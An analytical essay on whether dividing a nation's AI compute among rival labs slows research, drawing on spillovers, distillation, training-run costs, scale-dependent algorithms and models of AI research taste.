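A leader with half the chips would run at 64% of pooled speed with no sharing, and at 83% if it could use half of its rivals' effort. Splitting slows the leader more when the elasticity is higher. At an elasticity of 1, a leader with a quarter of the chips would run at 25% of pooled speed with no sharing, and at 62.5% if it could use half of its rivals' effort. Sharing therefore becomes more valuable if automation raises the elasticity.

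Rivals could also sell their findings to each other. In his lecture, Williamson restates Ronald Coase's result that if bargaining cost nothing, people would reach an efficient arrangement whoever owned what. Four AI projects would then trade chips and results until they worked like one. In practice, research is hard to sell because a buyer can't judge a secret without seeing it, and has little reason to pay after seeing it. Labs that compete for the same customers also have reason to refuse any price a rival would pay.

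Projects can learn each other's findings through sharing or leaks, but their chips remain separate, so they get only some of the benefits of pooling compute. Even if four projects shared all their findings, they would repeat one another's largest computation if each trained its own frontier model.

### How findings travel between labs

AI labs often find the same things independently. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that every frontier company regularly discovers ways to get the same result from less training compute. He said savings of about 1.2 times are frequent, 2 times occasional, and 10 times rare. Writing in the week after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, he expected American companies to match DeepSeek's efficiency soon without copying, because they were on the same trend. Amodei was arguing for export controls on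 chips and had reason to play down DeepSeek's achievement, but he was also well placed to know what Anthropic had found for itself.

Independent rediscovery and sharing both keep rivals close together, but only sharing speeds up the leader. If four labs each spend six months finding the same improvement, they stay level, but the leader gains nothing from the other three, so their effort counts as zero in the formula. Amodei's remark is therefore evidence that splitting compute wastes effort, at least for the ordinary improvements that everybody finds.

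Findings also pass between labs, sometimes on very little information. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists gossip, job moves and reconstruction from public hints as ways this happens. A small academic team knew only some high-level features of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Within seven months it had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a standard test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs built their own within months, some with several times less training compute. The essay also repeats a secondhand claim that Anthropic built one in about two weeks. If true, Anthropic probably had most of the pieces already.

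Just knowing that something is possible seems to help a great deal. A lab that has seen o1 no longer has to wonder whether reasoning models are worth the compute. But these examples may be unusually easy cases. Amodei points out that R1 appeared when reinforcement learning for reasoning was new, so a little spending produced large gains and anyone with a strong base model could do the same. He expected this to end quickly as companies scaled the method up.

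Researchers who change labs carry more detail than public hints do, including which ideas failed. Epoch AI gives the example of researchers leaving OpenAI for Mistral AI, a French company with much less compute, but notes that people also move the other way. Richer labs can pay more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn roughly twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Published findings also move in both directions, since large labs still follow the academic literature and study open models. Among four projects of similar size, we expect findings to reach the leader as well as leave it, through both hiring and publication.

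Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, mainly helps followers. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). That September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named those companies and three more in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies describe distillation as the core of the six firms' development strategy and conclude that it significantly shortens their development times.

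Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. This helps followers a lot, but a leader can learn much less from the outputs of weaker models. A national total that counted distillation as a spillover would therefore overstate how much trailing projects contribute to the frontier.

### How much gets through

Labs differ more in how efficiently they use compute than they would if findings spread completely. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected training compute and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They separated the effects of compute, progress shared by all developers, lasting advantages of particular developers, and differences between individual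 models.

Shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last thirds of the period. But DeepSeek also used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as a typical small developer, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Lasting differences between developers explained about 14% of the variation in scores. Some of these differences may reflect better data or a stronger teacher model rather than secret algorithms, and "shared" progress may include discoveries that several labs made separately.

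Efficiency varied surprisingly widely among models from the same company. After accounting for developer and release period, models near the top of the range turned compute into test scores 41 times as efficiently as those near the bottom. Some of the models were probably built for purposes other than doing well on this test. Even so, we shouldn't assume, as the replication argument does, that a finding immediately reaches every team in an organisation.

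Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute, which rose almost 5,000-fold among the top models in their data. Greenblatt instead credits algorithms with about two thirds of AI progress. If Mertens and colleagues are closer to the truth, spillovers can restore less of what is lost when compute is split.

Some improvements also help a smaller project less, even if it copies them. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that the largest algorithmic gains in the history of language models appeared only with large amounts of compute. This effect may be small for four equal projects, since each still has a quarter of the pooled compute.

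MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers with far less compute than the American leaders, still use much more of it for experiments than for final training runs, according to Epoch AI. This suggests that they can't simply pick up what others have learned, since they would then have little reason to devote so much compute to experiments.

One estimate of how much rivals' research helps comes from other industries. Epoch AI cites a paper in which a 10% rise in research spending by other firms working on similar technology raised a firm's market value by 2–3%. If a lab's research speed responded in the same proportion, the formula would imply that each of four equal projects, with an elasticity of 0.65, can use about 15–29% of its rivals' effort. The leader would then move at 52–61% of pooled speed. This is only a rough guess, because market value is a poor stand-in for research speed, but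 it is well below the half-sharing case.

### Small gaps between rivals

The leading labs are very close. In spring 2026, the scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (158), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (157), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 (156) and Meta's Muse Spark (155). These differences are smaller than the uncertainty on each score. In late November, the industry newsletter *AI* gave Anthropic and OpenAI the same model score, 174 (Parekh, 2026).

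Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a few months behind proprietary ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a proprietary model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. On Epoch AI's index, the lag averaged four months in the first part of the year.

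Particular skills can take longer to spread. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, and about seven months in reasoning about assembling IKEA furniture. The British government's AI institute found a lag of four to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Chinese models as a group have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and Epoch AI found gaps of four to 14 months. All these lags are between public models. Raschka notes that the leading labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, which would make the true lags longer.

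Catching up has taken little compute as well as little time. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, estimates that the training compute needed to match an existing capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. At those rates, a project that trains with a quarter of the leader's compute could match the leader's present model in four to six months. With a tenth of the compute, it would take seven to ten months.

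These small gaps don't show that little is lost by splitting, because they compare split projects with one another, and nobody has observed a pooled one. Four labs would finish level if they shared everything and ran at 100% of pooled speed. They would also finish level if they shared nothing, made the same discoveries in parallel and ran at 41%. A follower's three-month lag is much better evidence of how fast the leader's knowledge spreads to others than of how much the leader learns from them.

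### How automation changes the flow

Automation would probably first weaken the spread of knowledge through people. An AI system that does research can't take a job at another lab or chat about its work with researchers there. As AI systems take over the detailed work, fewer people in each project would understand its methods, so rivals would have fewer people worth hiring. Theft would matter more, since one stolen model could give a rival much of what a project had learned. But rivals could not plan their research around a single large theft as they can around a steady flow of papers and new colleagues.

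Labs may also publish less. Companies have let human researchers publish partly because the researchers value it, and that reason doesn't apply when AI systems do the research. Anthropic showed the same caution about disclosure when it redacted material from METR's report. Distillation depends on access to the leader's best models, and Epoch AI points out that labs could keep those for themselves or for selected customers. A lab has more reason to restrict access to its strongest model once that model does most of its research.

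Even if every finding still leaked, the delay in reaching other projects could set them back. Suppose each finding takes four months to spread, and the projects don't repeat one another's work in the meantime. The leader then knows at least everything that all the projects together knew four months ago, so it is at most four months behind a pooled project, a modest lag that doesn't grow over time.

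If all research went ten times faster but leaks still took four months, each leak would be 40 months out of date at today's pace of research. A rival could rediscover in about 18 days a finding that would take it six months today, so nobody would wait for the leak. The projects would duplicate each other's work, and the usable share of rivals' effort would fall towards zero. A short sprint would make this worse. If a pooled project could reach some goal in three months, a leader with a quarter of the chips, working alone, would move at 41% of that speed. It would be just over halfway to the goal when the first leak arrived after four months.

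The four-month delay might shrink because AI systems can do the copying too. Anthropic cites a benchmark on reproducing published research results, on which AI systems went from succeeding about 20% of the time in 2024 to nearly the maximum score fifteen months later. In October, Epoch AI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could do something closer to reverse engineering. It took security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, worked out the flaws behind them, and built working attacks for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. A model that can do this might also reconstruct a rival's training method from a product announcement and a few thousand answers from the rival's model, although rivals reveal much less about their training than Firefox's developers reveal about their code.

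If copying discoveries speeds up as much as making them, the two effects cancel, and splitting compute slows progress about as much as it does now. The analysis and coding involved in copying could speed up that much, but other parts could not. The copying lab still has to test what it has reconstructed, which takes experiment compute, and it may need a new training run to use the result. Meanwhile, the lab that made the discovery moves further ahead.

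## Which parts of AI research cannot be divided?

Small experiments are easy to divide, since a hundred of them will produce the same results whether they run in one project or in four. Rival projects can't split a frontier training run this way. The run adjusts the parameters of a single model (the numbers that determine its behaviour) in a long series of steps, each starting from the result of the one before. A project can spread the run over tens of thousands of chips because those chips constantly exchange their adjustments, but rival projects don't exchange theirs. If four of them each train a model on a quarter of the chips, the nation gets four weaker models, and combining them afterwards doesn't produce the model that one run on all the chips would have.

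A small project could partly make up for having fewer chips by training for longer. But a model that takes two years to train will have two-year-old algorithms when it is finished, and a rival that started a year later with better ones may overtake it. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of chips. Frontier runs have grown 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and on that trend they would reach nine months around 2027.

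If automation speeds up technological progress, this limit becomes shorter. Suppose that the available technology improves at a steady rate $g$, and that a project wants the best possible model by a certain date. A run of length $T$ gets more chip time the longer it is, but its methods are $T$ out of date when it ends. Its effective compute (physical compute multiplied by software efficiency) is therefore proportional to $T e^{-gT}$, which is largest when $T = 1/g$. A limit of nine months corresponds to technology that gets about 3.8 times better each year. If $g$ were ten times higher, the limit would be under four weeks. Real projects can change some of their methods during a run, so the true limit is longer. But a pooled project faces the same limit with four times the chips, so the smaller one can't make up the difference by training for longer.

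### What a fourfold larger run buys

Scaling laws predict how much better a model gets when a project trains it with more compute. They measure quality by the loss, which is how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, and usually take the form

$$L = L_{\infty} + a\,C^{-b}.$$

Here $C$ is training compute, $a$ is a constant and $L_{\infty}$ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports an exponent $b$ of 0.093 for modern language models and cites other measurements of up to 0.154. Quadrupling compute therefore cuts the removable part of the loss by 12% to 19%.

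Small reductions in loss have required large increases in compute. The training compute of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, so a run four times larger is worth about a year of that growth. It is worth less when algorithms improve quickly, only four to six months at the catch-up rates that MIRI estimated.

Loss has recently been falling much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses OpenAI published for 13 of its models on a set of its own code. The logarithm of perplexity, a standard form of the loss, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is about seven times as fast. We can't tell from the curve alone how much of this came from larger runs and how much from better algorithms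 or data.

These losses describe models after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later stages add a good deal, so it matters how much they depend on pretraining. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's article on the data, argues that methods other than pretraining mostly harness intelligence that pretraining has already built. In a reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, sees drawbacks in basing safety limits on loss but agrees that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be. If they are right, a project with a weaker pretrained model can't easily make up the difference later.

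### Training the same model four times

Separate projects also carry out several frontier training runs where the nation might need only one. Suppose four equal projects each use 30% of their compute for training. Each run takes 7.5% of the national total, and together the four leave 70% for research. A pooled project that trained one model of the same size would have 92.5% left, almost a third more. In general, if $n$ equal projects each use a share $t$ of their compute for training, pooling raises research compute from $1-t$ to $1-t/n$ of the total.

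But 30% is too high for the companies with known budgets. Josh You estimated about 10% for OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026) used the same method in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* and found 12.3% at Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies. The spending figures come from the companies' IPO filings and cover roughly a year each. MiniMax's share may be unusual, since one video model accounts for about 40% of its training cost. Without its video models, the share would be around 12%.

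The table applies the formula to each of these shares. The last column uses an elasticity of 0.65 and assumes that the four projects already share every finding, so it shows only the effect of the repeated runs.

| Share of compute spent on final runs | Left for research, four projects | Left for research, pooled, same-size run | Increase in research compute | Increase in research speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
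| 9.6% (OpenAI) | 90.4% | 97.6% | 8% | 5% |
| 12.3% (Z.ai) | 87.7% | 96.9% | 11% | 7% |
| 22.6% (MiniMax) | 77.4% | 94.4% | 22% | 14% |
| 30% (assumed) | 70% | 92.5% | 32% | 20% |

So four projects that shared everything would run at about 95% of a smoothly run pooled project's speed with OpenAI's ratio, and 88% with MiniMax's. In the previous section's table, they matched its speed.

Denain and Wu warn that they measured spending rather than calculations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during training runs, so the final runs' share of calculations is probably higher than their share of spending. Spending is still the better measure for this purpose, because a merger would free time on chips, and experiments would use that time less efficiently than training runs do.

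The larger uncertainty is how much of the remaining compute also goes to repeated work. The remaining compute includes producing artificial training data, training unreleased models, and running scaling experiments before a big run. Each of four rivals has to do much of this itself. If repeated work took another 20% of the budget, OpenAI's case would be close to the table's bottom row.

A pooled project could also keep research compute where it was and put all four training budgets into one run, four times as large. With OpenAI's ratio, this looks much better than moving the compute saved on duplicate runs into research, which would make research 5% faster and put the project about 18 days ahead after a year. The larger run would put it four to six months ahead of a quarter-sized one even at MIRI's fast catch-up rates, although near-frontier experiments would then take more compute, as in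 Whitfill and Wu's second version. The project could also choose something in between, such as a run of twice the size, which would leave 95.2% of the compute for research.

### Improvements that need scale

Larger runs would matter more if some of the best algorithms worked well only in large runs. Researchers call these scale-dependent improvements. Josephson, whose argument about them is in the previous section, and a team at the University of Chicago tested several improvements on a version of GPT-2 reduced from 1.5 billion parameters to about 165 million. For each improvement, the team estimated how much more compute the model would need to reach the same loss without it.

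Three improvements that help at every scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5 times on the small model tested. A fourth, multi-query attention, mainly saves memory and gave no gain in training at this size. For improvements that do need scale, Josephson used published estimates of 10 to 50 times or more, nearly all from the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) and its derivatives. He thinks such improvements account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain. But this compares measurements on one small model with published estimates for large ones. The team did not test the same improvement at several sizes, which would be needed to see whether its benefit grows with scale.

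Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern Transformer and swapped its components for older versions, one at a time, to measure how much each newer one had helped. Most improved efficiency less than twofold. All the changes since the LSTM, the design that Transformers replaced, together improved it 7.9-fold, while multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. So if four rivals each find a separate improvement and then share them, the nation may get much less than the product of the four gains.

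Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for Transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. When they extended the trend lines to the training runs of 2017, the ratio was about 77.

They then extended the lines to 2023, when they put the compute of a typical notable model at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations:

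| Source of the gain, at 2023 compute | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with early Transformers | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7× |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6× |
| All together | about 3,360× |

The first two depend on scale, and they make up 88% of the total gain, measured logarithmically because the gains multiply. For a training run of $10^{16}$ operations, total progress over the same years might be only about 20-fold. On these figures, most of the well-known improvement in algorithms was available only to developers who were also training much larger models.

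The figure of 352 is extrapolated a long way from very small models, and a small error in the slope of either line would change it a lot. When Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the difference between the slopes by 25%, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. The result also depends heavily on one invention, and their study only covers the period up to 2023, before reasoning models.

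Four projects with a quarter of the chips each would still get much of the benefit of a scale-dependent improvement. In the study, the advantage of a modern design over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year while compute grows 4.1-fold, so a fourfold increase in compute makes the advantage only about 1.6 times larger. If another improvement as scale-dependent as the Transformer gave a quarter-sized project a 100-fold advantage, it would give the pooled project about a 160-fold advantage.

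### Can small projects find them?

A project has to recognize an improvement before it can use it, and this may be harder for small projects. An idea that makes little difference in a small test can be very valuable in a large run, and some such ideas may even make results worse in the small test. For example, researchers tested multi-query attention in 2019 mostly on small models, where memory was not a serious problem, so its benefits weren't obvious until models grew.

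Small experiments have misled researchers even about scaling laws. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing training compute between a larger model and more data. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase the two in equal proportion, which meant using much more data than the 2020 rule recommended. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small models in the original experiments. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the two rules perform about equally well over the range that the 2020 experiments covered and diverge beyond it. More experiments of the same size might therefore not have revealed the problem.

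However, Gundlach and colleagues' own data give some reason to doubt that small projects would miss the largest improvements. A modern Transformer already beat the LSTM by a factor of 7.9 at the smallest scales they compared. A small laboratory would have badly underestimated the Transformer's advantage at larger scales, but would still have had good reason to keep working on it.

DeepSeek is another counterexample. The final training run for its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours, less than a tenth of the roughly 31 million that Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took on more powerful chips. V3 still relied on several improvements that Josephson classes as scale-dependent, including a mixture-of-experts design (which uses only part of the model for each piece of text), and DeepSeek had enough compute to make them work.

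Tom Davidson has objected to Josephson's view on similar grounds, arguing that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though only a few runs are at the frontier. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading lab now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which few others could have afforded until recently. Researchers can probably pick out the promising ideas from tests of this size. If so, Josephson's reply helps explain why academics struggle to compete, but it is only a weak argument against splitting compute among four leading labs, because all four could run such tests.

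The size of the decisive test determines how much splitting compute hurts. If one test takes 1% of the nation's annual research compute, a pooled project can run 100 a year and each of four equal projects can run 25. If it takes 10%, the pooled project can run ten and each of the four can run two. At 30%, the pooled project can run three and the smaller projects can't run any. Four equal projects are shut out only when a single test takes more than 25% of the annual total, and such a test would be extraordinarily large. With a hundred equal projects, the threshold would be 1%.

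Splitting compute among a handful of large labs mostly reduces the number of large tests each lab can run, so each has to be more selective about which ideas it tries at scale.

### How big are the runs at the frontier?

Kaplan's December statement suggests that very large runs have mattered less lately than many outsiders assumed. He wrote that most of the growth in capabilities in recent years has come from algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under $10^{26}$ operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

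Discussing the statement in *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) notes that an Anthropic researcher confirmed that the figure includes the later stages of training. A commenter replied that "most" does not rule out the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. Those models would be the most relevant here, since a pooled project would presumably want to train models of that kind.

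By Denain and Wu's method, a training run of $10^{26}$ operations would cost roughly $250 million if chips rent for $2.25 an hour and run at a quarter of their peak speed, the middle of the ranges they use. At the expensive end of both ranges, it would cost about $560 million. Going by Downing's estimates, Anthropic had around $6 billion of compute for research and development in the first half of 2026, so one such run would have taken between 4% and 9% of that budget. This comparison is crude because the prices are for the older chips that Chinese developers rent, later stages of training use chips less efficiently, and Anthropic trains several models a year. Still, it suggests that repeating one frontier run in four projects would not waste a large part of a nation's compute.

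Kaplan's claim about algorithms can be right even if, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, the growth of compute could explain most algorithmic progress, because a gain that depends on scale can be credited to either algorithms or compute. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) invents an example in which a new design gives a 1.1-fold gain in a run of $10^{20}$ operations and a fourfold gain in a run of $10^{25}$. A company that discovers the design early and later scales up will credit algorithms with the full fourfold gain, although the design would have given almost nothing at the old scale.

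Davidson guesses that this only slightly undermines forecasts of very fast software progress on a fixed stock of chips, because companies probably compare each model with one from a few months or a year before, when training runs weren't much smaller. In another invented example, training compute triples in a year and the measured gain from algorithms is about threefold, compared with the 2.5-fold gain there would have been at constant compute. If he is right, most of the recent gains that Kaplan credits to algorithms did not depend on ever larger runs.

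Kaplan also wrote that compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. That can be true even if training runs are modest, as long as the compute goes mainly into experiments, as it did at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied. But experiments are the part of the research that projects can divide. A nation that splits its chips among several projects would then lose less from training smaller models than from the projects repeating each other's experiments and keeping their results secret.

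### What automation does to the indivisible share

Running AI researchers is the easiest use of a project's chips to divide. Each copy of a model needs only enough chips to hold it, so the same chips can run 10,000 copies as one group or as four groups of 2,500. This use is also growing fast. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson) reports that rate for OpenAI's researchers, with usage valued at the prices customers pay. Growth at that rate can't last long, because a company that starts at 12% of research compute, the share Anthropic reported for July, would reach 96% after three doublings.

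Researchers will probably run more experiments as well. OpenAI finds that its own researchers are doing so as agents take over parts of their work. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to increase its research compute in proportion, because extra ideas are of little use until somebody tests them. Tadepalli estimates that accounting for this lowers the share of Anthropic's acceleration due to AI from METR's estimate of 80% to less than half.

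If experiments and AI researchers use more of a project's compute, a smaller share is left for final training runs. Suppose running AI researchers comes to use 30% of the compute and everything else shrinks in proportion. The share OpenAI uses for final runs would then fall from 9.6% to 6.7%, and merging four such projects would raise their research compute by about 5% instead of 8%.

Reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, lies between these cases. Most of its compute goes into generating the attempts. Separate groups of chips can do this with little communication, as long as they regularly receive the updated model. This makes reinforcement learning easier than pretraining to spread over distant data centres. Spreading it over rival projects is harder, because each project's attempts train only its own model. Rivals could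 specialise, one in coding and another in biology, but none would have a model with all the skills unless they shared tasks or learned from one another's outputs.

Large gains from reinforcement learning haven't needed a pooled project so far. The blogger nostalgebraist observes, in a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. He suggests that both speed-ups came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later. METR instead credits most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI assistance. If nostalgebraist is right, a single company developed the method, but a rival took about a year to get the same benefit.

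Some effects of automation would increase the indivisible share. If algorithms improved every few weeks, models would go out of date much sooner, and each project would have reason to train new ones more often. Large tests could also become scarcer relative to ideas. A million AI researchers might quickly learn all they could from small experiments and be left with many proposals that only a near-frontier run could settle, unless they also got better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. There is little evidence on how these effects would balance.

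On present evidence, the share of compute used for work that cannot be divided seems more likely to shrink than to grow, because the fastest-growing uses are the easiest to divide. The larger frontier training run would also become a smaller share of what a nation gains by pooling its compute. If automated research compressed five years of progress at MIRI's rates into one year, the head start from a run four times larger would be at most a tenth of that year's progress. The head start would matter more if the larger model were also a better researcher and so sped up all later research.

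## Does a compute advantage compound?

A project with more chips can train a better model. Once models do the research, a better model also finds improvements faster, and those improvements go into the next model. If this feedback loop is strong, four times the compute could make research more than four times as fast. If it is weak, the larger project gets a head start, but smaller projects can follow some months behind.

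### Better models choose better experiments

In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the loop works mostly through research taste. The model calculates research effort by multiplying experiment throughput by taste. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the forecasters, explains why taste matters so much. A project that could write any code instantly would still have the same chips and the same judgement about what to run on them. Doubling its taste, though, would double what it gets from every experiment without extra chips.

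An AI's taste in the model rises as a power $m$ of its effective compute. Each project spends fixed percentages of its chips on training, experiments and AI coders, so a project with four times the chips also trains its model with four times the compute. Let $C$ be the project's compute, $S$ the efficiency of its software, and $k$ the elasticity of experiment throughput, which lies between 0.5 and 0.65 when chips and coders grow together. Research effort is then

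$$R \propto C^{k}\,(C S)^{m} = C^{k+m}\,S^{m}.$$

At a given level of technology, $S$ is fixed, so the compute elasticity is $k+m$ once AI systems choose the experiments. While people choose them, taste doesn't depend on chips and the elasticity is only $k$. In the model, AI systems replace the human researchers whose taste is worse than theirs, so the elasticity rises gradually from $k$ toward $k+m$. The forecasters did not publish the sum $k+m$. It is deduced from their equations, which they wrote to forecast one leading project, not to compare several.

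A footnote to the December 2025 version gives a median $m$ of 0.248, so ten times the effective compute makes the experiments an AI chooses about 1.8 times as valuable. Adding $m$ to a throughput elasticity of 0.65 gives a compute elasticity of about 0.90.

The value of $m$ is mostly informed guesswork. Lifland says the forecasters surveyed people about how much more value the best researchers at AI companies get from each experiment than median ones do, and settled on a ratio of 3.7. They then estimated how fast AI systems would cross that range from how fast they had crossed the human range in other fields. Nobody had publicly measured how taste itself improves. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that ten times the effective compute moves an AI up by about 1.2 standard deviations among human professionals, with huge error bars.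 In the AI Futures Model the best researchers are 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so as a rough check, his guess implies an $m$ of about 0.22.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project revised these settings, partly because of a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. Lifland raised the ratio to 4 and also raised the speed at which AI taste improves. His two colleagues assume even faster improvement. If the settings convert to $m$ as before, the three forecasters' values of $m$ are now about 0.29, 0.36 and 0.375. The compute elasticity would then be between 0.94 and 1.025, again with a throughput elasticity of 0.65. With a throughput elasticity of 0.60, it would be below 1 for all three forecasters.

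An elasticity of 1 matters because it decides whether several projects that share findings but not models can together keep up with one. Suppose $n$ equal projects publish every finding at once and never duplicate work, so that all have the same $S$. Each has $1/n$ of the compute, and their combined effort relative to that of a pooled project is

$$n \times \left(\frac{1}{n}\right)^{k+m} = n^{\,1-k-m}.$$

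If $k+m$ is below 1, several separate projects do more research in total than one pooled project. If it is above 1, the pooled project does more, because each separate project relies on a model with worse judgement, and sharing published findings doesn't make up for that.

Under the formula, each project has its own diminishing returns. If diminishing returns instead apply across the whole field, four projects that share everything have the same total throughput as one pooled project, and lose only the factor $4^{m}$ because their models are weaker. The table shows both cases for four equal projects, at a throughput elasticity of 0.65.

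| Exponent on taste, $m$ | Compute elasticity | One project's speed, nothing shared | Combined speed, all shared, field-wide diminishing returns | Same, local diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (people choose the experiments) | 0.65 | 41% | 100% | 162% |
| 0.25 (December 2025 median) | 0.90 | 29% | 71% | 115% |
| 0.29 (Lifland, August 2026) | 0.94 | 27% | 67% | 109% |
| 0.375 (highest of the three) | 1.025 | 24% | 59% | 97% |

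All percentages are relative to the speed of a pooled project. If the pooled project can run well as four internal teams, it doesn't need an elasticity above 1 to outpace four rivals. Every team could use the one large model, so the project would have better taste along with whatever the rivals gain from being small. Its advantage over four rivals who shared everything would then be a factor of $4^{m}$, or about 1.4 at the December median.

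### How solid is the sum?

Some of the assumptions behind $k+m$ favour the pooled project. One is that an experiment of a given size is equally useful whatever the size of the main model. If useful experiments have to get larger as the training run does, as in Whitfill and Wu's version with near-frontier experiments, a project that trains a model four times as large may run no more of them than before. Research would then speed up by little more than the factor of about 1.4 that comes from taste.

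A larger model also takes more compute to run. A project that increases model size and data in equal proportion doubles the model's size when it quadruples training compute, so four times the chips run only about twice as many copies. With a weight of 0.65 on compute in the throughput formula, this would lower the elasticity by about 0.09. In the AI Futures Model, AI coders get more done per chip as effective compute rises, which works in the other direction. The calculation leaves out both effects.

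The taste exponent matters only to the extent that AI systems choose the research, and measurements of their judgement conflict. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. On its 92 pairs, it estimates that an expert would agree with the preferred answer 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, and every other model was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. But the AI Futures Project reports preliminary results from P-Zero in which Claude Opus 5, one of the models that did no better than chance on *TASTE*, matched human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers.

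Perhaps models judge well where they can learn from clear results, and badly where experts disagree. The researchers in the TASTE study agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals, so the test may also partly measure one community's preferences. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer. That suggests a project with spare chips might improve a model's judgement somewhat by running it for longer, without a larger training run, though no other model tested improved reliably with longer reasoning.

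A model without separate research taste gives a much smaller rise. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, has eight parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33. People do the tasks that AI systems can't yet do, and research proceeds at a speed of

$$\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta},$$

apart from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. Here $L$ is human labour, $f$ is the share of tasks that AI systems have taken over, and $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ are the exponents on labour and compute. As $f$ rises, the same people can concentrate on fewer tasks. Since $f$ depends on effective compute, a larger project automates more and gains labour that way.

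Differentiating gives an elasticity of $\zeta + \alpha v f$ for chips alone, where $v$ measures how quickly extra effective compute automates tasks. At the midpoints of Kwa's ranges, this elasticity rises from about 0.72 now to 0.76 as automation nears completion. If the human staffs merge too, it rises from 0.93 to 0.97. Automation adds less than 0.05 in both cases, while taste adds about 0.25 or more in the AI Futures Model. Kwa warns that progress could be faster than the model predicts if superhuman taste makes research far more efficient. The case for steeply rising returns to pooling therefore depends heavily on taste, which researchers have only begun to measure.

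### More copies or more capable ones

Better judgement and more researchers are not interchangeable, although many growth models treat them that way. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli objects that such models imply enough first-year computer science students could outdo one exceptional AI researcher. He separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much research each chip yields on those tasks. The tasks complement one another, so too little work on one kind slows research overall.

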